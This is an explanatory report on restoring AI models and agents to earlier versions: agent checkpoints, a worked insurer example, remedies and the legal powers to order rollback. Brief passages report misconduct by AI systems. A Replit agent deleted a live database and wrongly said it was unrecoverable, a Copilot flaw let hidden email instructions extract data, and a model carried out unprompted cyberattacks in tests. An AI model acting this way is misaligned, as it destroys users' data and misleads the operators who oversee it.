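An agent's state changes with every step it takes, so restoring it is separate from restoring the model. Many developers build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that handles memory, tools and the order of steps. LangGraph, a widely used framework, saves copies of the agent's state as the agent works. It calls these copies checkpoints, although they contain no weights. If something goes wrong, the developer can load an earlier copy and let the agent continue from there.

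Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that LangGraph's "time travel" feature runs the steps after a restored checkpoint again on a live model, which may give different answers, and that nothing seals the saved copy against changes. Steps that use tools may run again too. An agent restored to the moment before it paid a supplier could pay twice, unless the bank's system recognised the second payment as a duplicate.

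Anthropic's Claude Code lets programmers rewind the conversation, the files the agent has edited, or both. Rewinding doesn't reverse changes the agent made by running commands, such as deleting a folder. Any restore function has limits of this kind, and the operator needs to know in advance what it can't reverse.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "rollback" in another sense, to mean voiding or undoing what an agent has done in the world. It proposes this as part of a shared infrastructure for agents, alongside ways of identifying them and reporting incidents. This kind of rollback depends on other parties. A bank can often reverse a payment, and a shop can cancel an order that hasn't left the warehouse, but once someone has read an email, nobody can undo that.

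There is little public testing of how well agents recover. In the NovaFabric tests described earlier, the software failed to replay most of the tasks that used tools. Even an agent that repeats a run consistently may still be wrong. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites a study of thousands of financial-agent runs that found no detectable link between the consistency of an agent's decisions and their accuracy.

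In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's live database and reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried the platform's restore function anyway, and it worked. The copy survived because the platform kept it and the agent could not delete it. An operator should not rely on the agent that caused the damage for advice on whether the damage is reversible.

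### The insurer's three choices

In the earlier tests, the insurer's agent gave wrong answers to 90 of 1,000 questions about slow leaks when it ran on the new weights with the new instructions. With every other combination, it gave four wrong answers or fewer. Suppose the insurer changed its instructions on day 14, two weeks after the vendor's update. The fault then lasted 28 days, and the agent held about 15,300 conversations in that time. If one conversation in 50 concerned slow leaks, and the agent got 9% of those wrong, it gave about 28 customers the wrong answer and recorded that answer in its memory of them.

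Suppose also that each conversation adds one entry to a customer's memory. By day 42 the agent has added about 23,000 entries since the update, and nearly all of them are sound.

| Choice | What the insurer loses | What stays wrong | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, memory from day 0 | All 23,000 entries | Nothing the agent wrote after the update, but data that customers have since had erased may return | A copy of the memories from day 0, or a full edit history; a list of later erasures |
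| Old weights, current memory | Nothing | The 28 wrong entries and any later entries based on them | None |
| Selective removal | The wrong entries, and any sound ones removed by mistake | Wrong entries that the search misses | When each entry was written, by which system version, what it replaced and what the agent had read |

**Old weights with old memory** gives the cleanest result but loses the most good entries. The agent would have no memory of claims that customers had opened in the past six weeks, although the insurer's claims system would still list them. Going back to day 14 instead would save about 7,700 entries, but the insurer can choose that date only because tests showed that its own change started the fault. Before restoring anything, it should copy the current memories, since the 28 wrong entries are evidence in any dispute with the affected customers. It would also have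 to repeat every erasure made since the restored copy was saved, unless it had already destroyed the encryption keys of the customers whose data was erased.

With **old weights and current memory**, the model improves but the mistaken entries remain. When one of the 28 customers next asks about a leak, the old model reads that the company has already told her she is covered, and may well repeat it. The old weights' error rate in testing, two or three in 1,000, would therefore be a poor guide to these conversations. The model might also repeat the mistake in new entries, dated after the insurer believed the problem was over.

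**Selective removal** is the best of the three if the records are good enough. A search for entries about leaks written since day 14 might return 300. Staff could read them in a day or two, delete the wrong ones and restore any sound entries the agent had overwritten. Entries that don't mention leaks are harder to catch. A customer who believed she was covered might have turned down optional plumbing insurance, and the agent might have written "does not need the plumbing add-on". That entry accurately records what she said, but it is based on the agent's mistake, and a search for "leak" would miss it.

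To find what a bad entry affected, the insurer needs to know which entries the agent had read before it wrote each new one. Its memory platform records when an entry changed and which session changed it, but not what the agent had read. NovaFabric stores these links between entries as a graph, so an investigator can start from one bad entry and list everything that depends on it. In a test on 10 million links, 99% of searches up to five steps deep finished within about 46 milliseconds. But nobody recorded the insurer's links at the time, and the insurer can't reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

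Under any of the three choices, customers would still believe what the agent told them. The insurer would have to write to them and might have to honour some of the answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

The insurer may not need the old weights. Restoring its old instructions and keeping the new weights would cut errors from 90 to 4 in 1,000, compared with 3 in 1,000 if it restored the old weights and kept the new instructions. The insurer could restore its instructions within minutes and without asking the vendor, which may be unwilling to run an old model for one customer. In this example, the old checkpoint is useful mainly for finding the cause of the errors.

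### When the old version is worse

Restoring an old version undoes any fixes developers have made since, as well as any mistakes. For example, restoring the early 2025 version of Microsoft 365 Copilot would bring back a flaw that let a hidden instruction in an email extract confidential data. The flaw would be more dangerous now because the researchers who found it have since published it.

Safeguards are less predictable, because newer versions often have better filters and more training in refusing dangerous requests but don't always behave better. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often in its tests than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations at significantly higher rates, according to Vanguard's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the same day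 that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope. An operator worried about agents that exceed their instructions might reasonably prefer the older GPT-5.6 Sol, though one worried about other weaknesses might not.

An old version may also no longer work well with the system around it. The operator may have rewritten the instructions for the new model or connected tools that the old one never used. If an agent's history has grown to 500,000 tokens under the new model, a predecessor that can read only 200,000 will not be able to take in all of it.

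Sometimes the restored version already contains the fault. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed a deeper bug in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. The bug sometimes produced completely wrong results. Restoring the old code stopped the symptoms, but the bug remained until Anthropic replaced the faulty calculation with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

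Old parts of a system can also return by accident. On 7 July 2025, an update to Grok's software restored instructions that xAI had already abandoned. They changed how the chatbot interpreted posts on X, and its replies became so offensive that the company apologised, as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The faulty version ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off and then deleted the old instructions. An archive of old versions therefore needs labels stating what was wrong with each, and the live system should not be able to load from it automatically. The federal agencies' advice on clean baselines also implies such checks, since a baseline is useful only if somebody has checked it.

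### Rollback and the alternatives

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, is an early framework for such decisions. It describes how a developer can respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release, by blocking particular users, limiting how often they call the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, or shutting the model down. The paper recommends that developers prepare these steps in advance and warn business customers about them. The framework applies only to models the developer runs itself, because nobody can recall weights the public has already downloaded.

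Public cases give some idea of how rollback compares with the other remedies.

| Remedy | What the operator must know or have | Speed in a public case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: change the instructions or code | Usually the cause | GPT-4o's prompt: the same night. Claude Code's memory bug: 15 days | May hide the fault or add a new one |
| Rollback | An earlier version that is sound and still runs | GPT-4o: about 24 hours | Undoes later repairs; leaves agent state as it was |
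| Restriction | Where the harm occurs | None of the cases above relied on one alone | Misses harm outside the restricted area |
| Shutdown | Only that the harm is serious | Grok: 16 hours after the faulty update | Everyone loses the service |

An operator can use both a patch and a rollback. OpenAI changed the prompt on Sunday night as a stopgap before the rollback. For the bug in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, Anthropic chose a patch. This let it keep the rest of its recent changes, but engineers first had to find the cause, which took over a week. A rollback can be faster because the operator only has to know that the earlier version worked, but even that can be hard to establish after several changes in the same month, as Anthropic had.

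Shutdown is the only one of the four that requires no knowledge of the system, but it is most disruptive when people depend on the service. If a hospital uses an agent to schedule operations, switching it off without a replacement could do more harm than a modest fault. A retained version that still runs makes shutdown less disruptive because the operator can use it as a replacement.

The obvious first step for the insurer is a restriction. On day 42 it could send every question about leaks to a human, even without knowing what had caused the error. It could then copy the memories and logs, restore its old instructions, and correct the customers' entries slowly enough for staff to read them. It would need the vendor to run the old weights only if testing had shown that the new weights gave wrong answers regardless of the instructions.

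## Who could order a return to an earlier version?

The 2025 and 2026 reversals described above were all the developers' own decisions. No court or government appears to have ordered a company to put an earlier version of an AI model back into use, and no law in the EU, the United States or China seems to grant that power expressly.

The law usually grants four powers separately: to inspect a model, to stop its use, to require a repair, and to require the developer to restore a named earlier version. A developer can obey a stop order by switching the model off, but to obey a restoration order it must still have the old version, be able to run it, and keep providing a service it may have wanted to end.

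### The European Union

Article 20 of the AI Act gives the first decision to the provider of a high-risk system. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The EU has postponed the chapter containing this duty until at least December 2027.

Under Article 79, which the EU did not postpone, market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police product safety) must evaluate an AI system if they have good reason to believe that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If an authority finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system in the authority's country. For high-risk systems, the authority can also see the documentation, the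 training data and, as a last resort, the source code. A company could choose to comply by going back to its last lawful version.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models and has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a model if the provider's documents don't show whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can demand access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It is less clear whether the office could demand a version the provider has withdrawn, because the article refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The Act leaves the detailed procedure to separate implementing rules.

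Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk-reducing measures only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can also offer commitments, such as returning to an earlier version of its model, and the Commission can make them binding. This is probably the easiest way for the EU to obtain a binding rollback.

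### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed text in the United States is a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

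Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control.

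If a repair could remove the risk, the order must describe the repair. But Section 8 does not let the Secretary compel the developer to make it or to restore an earlier version, so the developer could leave the model switched off.

The Secretary could still bring about a rollback indirectly. Suppose a developer has released versions 1 to 4 and the fault first appeared in version 3. An order suspending versions 3 and 4 would leave version 2 as the newest one available. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also cover any model made by modifying the weights of a suspended one, so a version 4 fine-tuned to remove the fault would stay suspended until the Secretary lifted the order. The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days, but until then it would have a reason to return to version 2 even if the repaired model was safer.

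Section 8 gives the Secretary no right to examine a model. For the largest developers, the bill relies on licensed private verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

The bill has not become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in a House committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before Democrats take over the House on 3 January 2027. That bill is apparently the wider Great American AI Act, from which this one came. Any bill that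 Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Other proposals for a federal law

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would grant broader powers. Government examiners would test models and inspect developers' safety practices from the start. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development or use, order specific mitigations and recall a deployed model. The blueprint does not mention returning to an earlier version, although that might count as a mitigation.

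ARI also wants developers to state in their published safety frameworks when they would stop developing or deploying a model. A developer could use the same document to name the version it would fall back on. Officials would then be enforcing the developer's own plan, which would be much easier to defend in court than imposing a version they chose themselves.

### Existing American powers

The FTC can demand documents and testimony from a company it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices, then settle or bring a case. A company could agree in a settlement to restore an earlier version. Without a settlement, the commission would have to show that a restoration order was reasonably related to the illegal conduct.

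State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, over its claims about how rarely the summaries contained made-up information. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers more about the product's accuracy and limits. The settlement did not require it to change the model.

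As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including any duty to give auditors access to weights. It does not list orders to withdraw or restore a model, so a state could apparently let its regulator order a return to an earlier version but could not make the developer let an outside auditor check that version first. Trahan's revised summary, published on 19 November, would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July, the FTC also proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy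 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Judges have the widest choice of remedies. A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what it requires, so an order to restore a model would have to identify the version precisely, perhaps by the hash of its weights and a dated copy of its instructions. Judges are reluctant to make a company do something new before trial. However, many courts say the purpose of a preliminary injunction is to preserve the last uncontested state of affairs, and a customer harmed by an update could argue that this means restoring the old version. The vendor could answer that running an old model for months is a continuing service, which the judge would have to supervise.

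The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 gives no one the power to order a return to an earlier version. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### China

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, explicitly require providers whose services are offered to the public to stop producing illegal content when it appears, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further), and report it to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order a correction by a deadline and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. A draft from April 2023 gave providers three months to retrain the model to keep the content from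 recurring, but the final text dropped that deadline.

The measures let the provider choose the correction. A provider facing suspension would probably restore an older model if officials suggested it, though no article requires it to.

### A car recall

Car regulators have more experience with faulty software. In October 2020 Tesla added a feature to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software that let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) raised this with Tesla at meetings on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature, which it disabled with a wireless update.

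Tesla agreed without an order from NHTSA, and it had a reason to, because the agency could have declared a safety defect and ordered a recall. But American law lets the manufacturer choose between repair, replacement and refund, and Tesla designed the repair. NHTSA can review a remedy that seems inadequate, as it did in April 2024 after crashes involving cars that had received an Autopilot update from a recall of two million vehicles.

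Tesla had used a rollback in an earlier recall. In October 2021, version 10.3 of the same test software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla put cars back on version 10.2 the next day and soon released a corrected version. It filed a recall for 11,704 cars within a week, so the regulator received formal notice after the rollback.

A similar system for AI would let the people who understand the model choose the remedy. It would need some way to confirm the change, though, because a model's customers, unlike a car's owner, usually can't look up which version is running.

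| Authority | Inspect | Stop use | Require a repair | Restore a named version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes; the company chooses how | Not expressly |
| European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Not expressly, but it can make a provider's offer binding |
| Commerce, under the FRONTIER Act | Through verifiers at the largest developers | Yes | No; the order only describes a repair | No |
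| Officials under ARI's blueprint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not expressly |
| FTC and state attorneys general | Documents and testimony | By settlement, or through a contested case | By settlement, or through a contested case | By settlement; otherwise untested |
| American courts | Through the evidence rules | Yes | Yes | Possibly; untested |
| Chinese authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes; the provider chooses how | Not expressly |
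| White House accord | No; companies accept an external auditor | No | No | No |
| NHTSA, for cars | Yes | Dealers may not sell unrepaired new cars | Yes; the maker chooses how | No |

### What officials should have to show

An official who wants to stop a model has to show that the current version is dangerous. Restoring an older version should also require showing that the older version is safer, which is a separate question.

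An old version can be less safe now than when people were using it, for the reasons given earlier, so it seems reasonable to require a test of both versions on the same inputs, with the surrounding system as it would actually run. The test could take days if the developer has kept the old version in working order. One could argue for a light burden because the developer once judged the old version fit for release and people used it for months.

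Normally only the developer has both versions, however, so officials who can't inspect the model would struggle to meet this burden and could make little use of a power to order a return to the earlier version.

The proposals also set different standards of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under ARI's blueprint, a court could uphold an order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

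### Speed, hearings and appeals

An order under either proposal could take effect immediately, so both would protect the public equally quickly. They differ in when someone outside the government would examine the order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too close. The rest of the schedule could run as follows:

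- On day 0 the order reaches the developer and takes effect.
- By day 10 the developer must ask for a hearing if it wants one.
- By day 40, if it asked on day 10, the Secretary must decide.
- On day 45 the order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.

A developer could challenge the law's constitutionality at any time, but could not otherwise go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. Under ARI's blueprint, an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

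The argument for the longer period is that a judge with only three days to understand a new technical danger would probably defer to the government anyway. But Mistral Large 3 was due to be deprecated less than 11 months after its release, so a 45-day suspension would have taken up more than an eighth of its commercial life. ARI's approach seems better for stop orders, because the court can extend an order while it considers the evidence. Restoration could follow more slowly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o voluntarily, and a reluctant developer would take longer. An official could first stop or restrict the faulty version, then compare the versions while it was off.

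If an appeal automatically suspended the order, developers would appeal to keep the new version running, even if it was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act therefore keeps the order in force during an appeal unless the court decides otherwise. Customers may then have to switch versions a second time if the developer wins. A 90-day order could also expire before the appeals court ruled, and a renewal would count as a new order. The developer should have to keep the withdrawn version until all appeals are over, so that it can be restored if an appeal succeeds.

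### Liability for the restored version

Suppose a regulator orders the insurer to go back to its old instructions, which contained a mistake about flood cover that the insurer had since corrected, and a customer relies on the wrong answer. The insurer would argue that it had only obeyed the order, and American law gives that argument some support. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that makers of generic drugs were not liable under state law for failing to strengthen warnings that federal law did not let them change. The customer might have no one to sue, because a claim against the government would also be difficult. Federal law generally protects officials' policy judgements from claims for damages, and states have similar protections.

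Developers would say they need immunity to obey a disputed order quickly. The objection is that a developer with full immunity has no financial reason to warn the regulator about faults in the old version, even though it may be the only one that knows about them. A narrower rule could grant immunity only when the developer had disclosed every serious fault it knew of before the return and the regulator went ahead anyway.

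The proposals do not directly address liability for harm caused by obeying an order. The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from claims over catastrophic harm unless they committed wilful misconduct, but Section 8 gives developers that obey an order no similar protection. Under ARI's blueprint, compliance would create no immunity or safe harbour. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives manufacturers a defence if a defect results from complying with legal requirements. It is uncertain whether an order to a single company would count as a legal requirement. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss such as an unpaid insurance claim.

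### Customers in other countries

A vendor often serves the same version everywhere. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment to include making a model available in foreign commerce, so the American Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that a European hospital depended on. The Secretary could limit an order to particular users or uses, which could spare the hospital but could also let the government cut off foreign customers while American ones kept the service.

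Regulators can limit an order to their own territory. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept it available elsewhere. OpenAI decided how to meet the authority's conditions, and restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

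A territorial limit is harder to apply to a restoration order because the vendor may have to run two versions at once. Users can also evade the limit by pretending to be elsewhere. But a worldwide order could require a company to restore a version that another government had banned. A territorial limit therefore seems the better default, with a wider order only when the danger crosses borders, as with a model that can break into other companies' computers.

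### Misuse by a government

A government that can choose which version of a model people use can influence what the model tells them. Officials might prefer an older version because it criticised them less, or because it refused fewer surveillance requests, and present the choice as a safety measure. They could also misuse a stop order, but that would be obvious to users, few of whom would notice a change of version.

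American officials may already be using informal pressure. ARI claims in its blueprint that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. LawAI criticised a federal decision against one company for relying on improvised and possibly unlawful authority and denying the company due process. LawAI wants Congress to replace such interventions with legislation.

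Section 8 partly addresses this. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could avoid this restriction by citing another reason. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, but provisional ones would go only to the developer and Congress, so the public might not learn of an order for up to 45 days. The Secretary could also act without the agreement of the department's Under Secretary for AI Security.

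Much would therefore depend on one politician, the Secretary. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions. Section 8 has no conflict-of-interest rule of its own, although general federal ethics law would apply.

The power to restore an earlier version would need tighter limits than the power to stop a model. The law could let officials restore only versions that the developer had released, require them to publish the test results, and forbid them to remove a safeguard that the current version has.

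### Terms of a restoration order

An order that followed from these arguments would contain at least the following terms:

1. It would identify the whole system version, not only the weights.
2. It would include the results of testing both versions and list the known faults of the old one.
3. It would let the developer repair security holes in the restored version.
4. It would require the developer to keep the withdrawn version, with its logs, and to copy agents' memories before changing them.
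5. It would state whom it covers, when it expires and what the developer must show to end it early.

Officials could also order a result and leave the method to the company, as NHTSA did with Tesla. Such an order is harder to check, because an auditor can confirm in minutes that a file is the right one but needs a well-designed test to find out whether a fault is gone. However, the company can't excuse a failure by saying it restored the version it was told to restore.

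### The insurer and its vendor

If the invented insurer is American, its main regulator is a state insurance department. Congress has left insurance mostly to the states, and the FTC can use its ordinary powers over insurers only where state law does not regulate them. State departments can examine an insurer's records, and in many states they can order an insurer to stop misrepresenting what its policies cover if it did so knowingly or often enough to amount to a general business practice. The insurer could argue that 28 wrong answers in about 15,300 conversations are too few to be a general business practice.

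The department has no general authority over the model's vendor. The FRONTIER Act would not help, because wrong answers about leaking pipes fall far short of a catastrophic risk. The FTC or a state attorney general could investigate the vendor, but would have to show that the vendor had done something unfair or deceptive, and changing the weights without changing the model's name might not be enough.

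| Part of the system | Who controls it | Who could most easily order a change | Wrong answers per 1,000 if only this part goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vendor | A court or the FTC, after a case against the vendor | 3 |
| Instructions | Insurer | State insurance department | 4 |
| Memories | Insurer | State insurance department | Not tested |

An order to the insurer alone would remove nearly all of the 90 errors. An order to the vendor could affect every other firm using the model, including firms whose instructions worked well with the new weights. The department could instead require the insurer to get fewer than 10 answers wrong in the same test, correct the 28 memory entries and write to the customers. The insurer could comply by restoring its old instructions.

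Suppose instead that the new weights had caused the fault regardless of the instructions. The insurer could still obey a stop order by sending questions about leaks to staff, but it could restore the old weights only if the vendor agreed. Its best protection would be a contract, signed before the update, that required notice of new weights and let it keep or return to the old ones for some months. The department could require such a contract before an insurer used rented models for customer advice, which would give the department some influence over the vendor even though it could not give the vendor orders.
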